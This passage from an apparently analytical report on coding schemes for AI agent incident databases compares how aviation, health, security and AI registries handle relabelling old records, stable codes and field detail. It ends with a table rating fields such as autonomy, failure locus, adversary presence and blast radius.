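| Framework for agents' failures | Logs, if companies keep them | Analysts can add factors, but there is no crosswalk yet |
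| Agent Incident Registry | Permanent identifiers, quotations and merge decisions | Versioned rules reassign OWASP categories |
| Study of 695 incidents | A structured summary of each incident | Researchers recoded 200 incidents after each change |
| Method for separating harm from use | The question and the estimates for two periods | An analyst can recalculate both periods with better data |

The clearest disagreement is about what to do with old records. Verizon relabels them all and the MIT team plans to do the same, while aviation authorities leave recoding to each user and health statisticians publish a ratio. Relabelling everything gives a cleaner chart, but it works only if the old sources contain the facts that the new categories need. A ratio requires less detail from the sources, but it can't correct individual records and becomes less accurate as the mix of cases changes.

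For AI agent incidents, relabelling seems the better default when a database has only a few thousand records and keeps its sources. The editors should still code a sample under both versions of the schema. None of the AI databases seems to have published such a comparison yet.

Practice also differs on whether a name or code can change meaning. MedDRA and ATT&CK keep old terms but don't allow new uses of them, and the Agent Incident Registry never reassigns an identifier. The FAA, Verizon and OWASP have kept a name or code while changing what it covers. An organisation that wants to keep a familiar name can add the year to it.

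There is less agreement on how much detail to collect. VERIS has many detailed fields, while WHO cut its patient-safety model to ten categories or fewer. The Agent Incident Registry's field for tool access is empty, which shows the risk of asking for too much detail.

In the study of 695 incidents, the researchers wrote a short structured summary of each incident before choosing any categories. Each summary covered the type of agent, the setting, the people affected, the failure and the consequences. The researchers could then merge categories that turned out to describe the same breakdown from different positions. A database could make a similar compromise by requiring a few plain facts and a link to an archived source, and leaving the finer fields optional.

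The cases differ on whether one classification should be official. NHTSA needs a single definition because companies' legal duties depend on it, while the AI Incident Database can use several taxonomies at once. The two approaches can work together if a regulator's label is one of several attached to an incident, along with the rule and version that produced it.

### Rating the fields

The ratings below apply the four tests for a field but split usefulness into detecting trends and preventing repeats. The first test assumes that coders have only public sources. "E" marks a rating based mainly on published results or on an incident described above, and "J" marks one that is mainly a judgment. "Mixed" means the evidence conflicts.

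Some of the ratings rest on thin evidence. The rating for agreement on effects comes from a pilot in which two experts graded the severity of ten incidents, and the ratings for agreement on failure locus come from coders who had complete logs. The evidence is mixed on whether the meaning of effects lasts. The FAA's count of the most serious runway incursions survived a new definition, but recorded harm in England's health service jumped after a change of system. No rating for trends or prevention rests on direct evidence, because nobody seems to have compared organisations that use different fields to see which learn more or have fewer repeat incidents.

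| Field | Can coders fill it in? | Do they agree? | Does its meaning last? | Useful for trends? | Useful for prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: several levels | Good (E) | Mixed (E) | Fair (J) | Fair (J) | Poor (J) |
| Autonomy: two bands | Good (E) | Good (E) | Good (J) | Fair (J) | Fair (J) |
| Autonomy: whether a person approved the harmful action | Poor (E) | Untested | Good (J) | Good (J) | Good (J) |
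| Failure locus: one label | Good (E) | Fair (E) | Fair (J) | Fair (J) | Poor (J) |
| Failure locus: several factors with evidence | Poor (E) | Fair (E) | Good (J) | Fair (J) | Good (J) |
| Adversary presence: yes or no | Good (E) | Untested | Poor (E) | Fair (J) | Fair (J) |
| Adversary presence: trigger, actor and intent | Fair (J) | Untested | Good (J) | Good (J) | Good (J) |
| Blast radius: what the agent could reach | Poor (E) | Untested | Good (J) | Poor (J) | Good (J) |
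| Blast radius: what it affected | Fair (E) | Poor (E) | Mixed (E) | Good (J) | Fair (J) |
| Blast radius: what anyone could undo | Poor (E) | Untested | Good (J) | Fair (J) | Good (J) |
| Confidence: one rating per record | Good (E) | Untested | Good (J) | Poor (J) | Poor (J) |
| Confidence: event, cause and each label | Fair (E) | Untested | Good (J) | Fair (J) | Good (J) |
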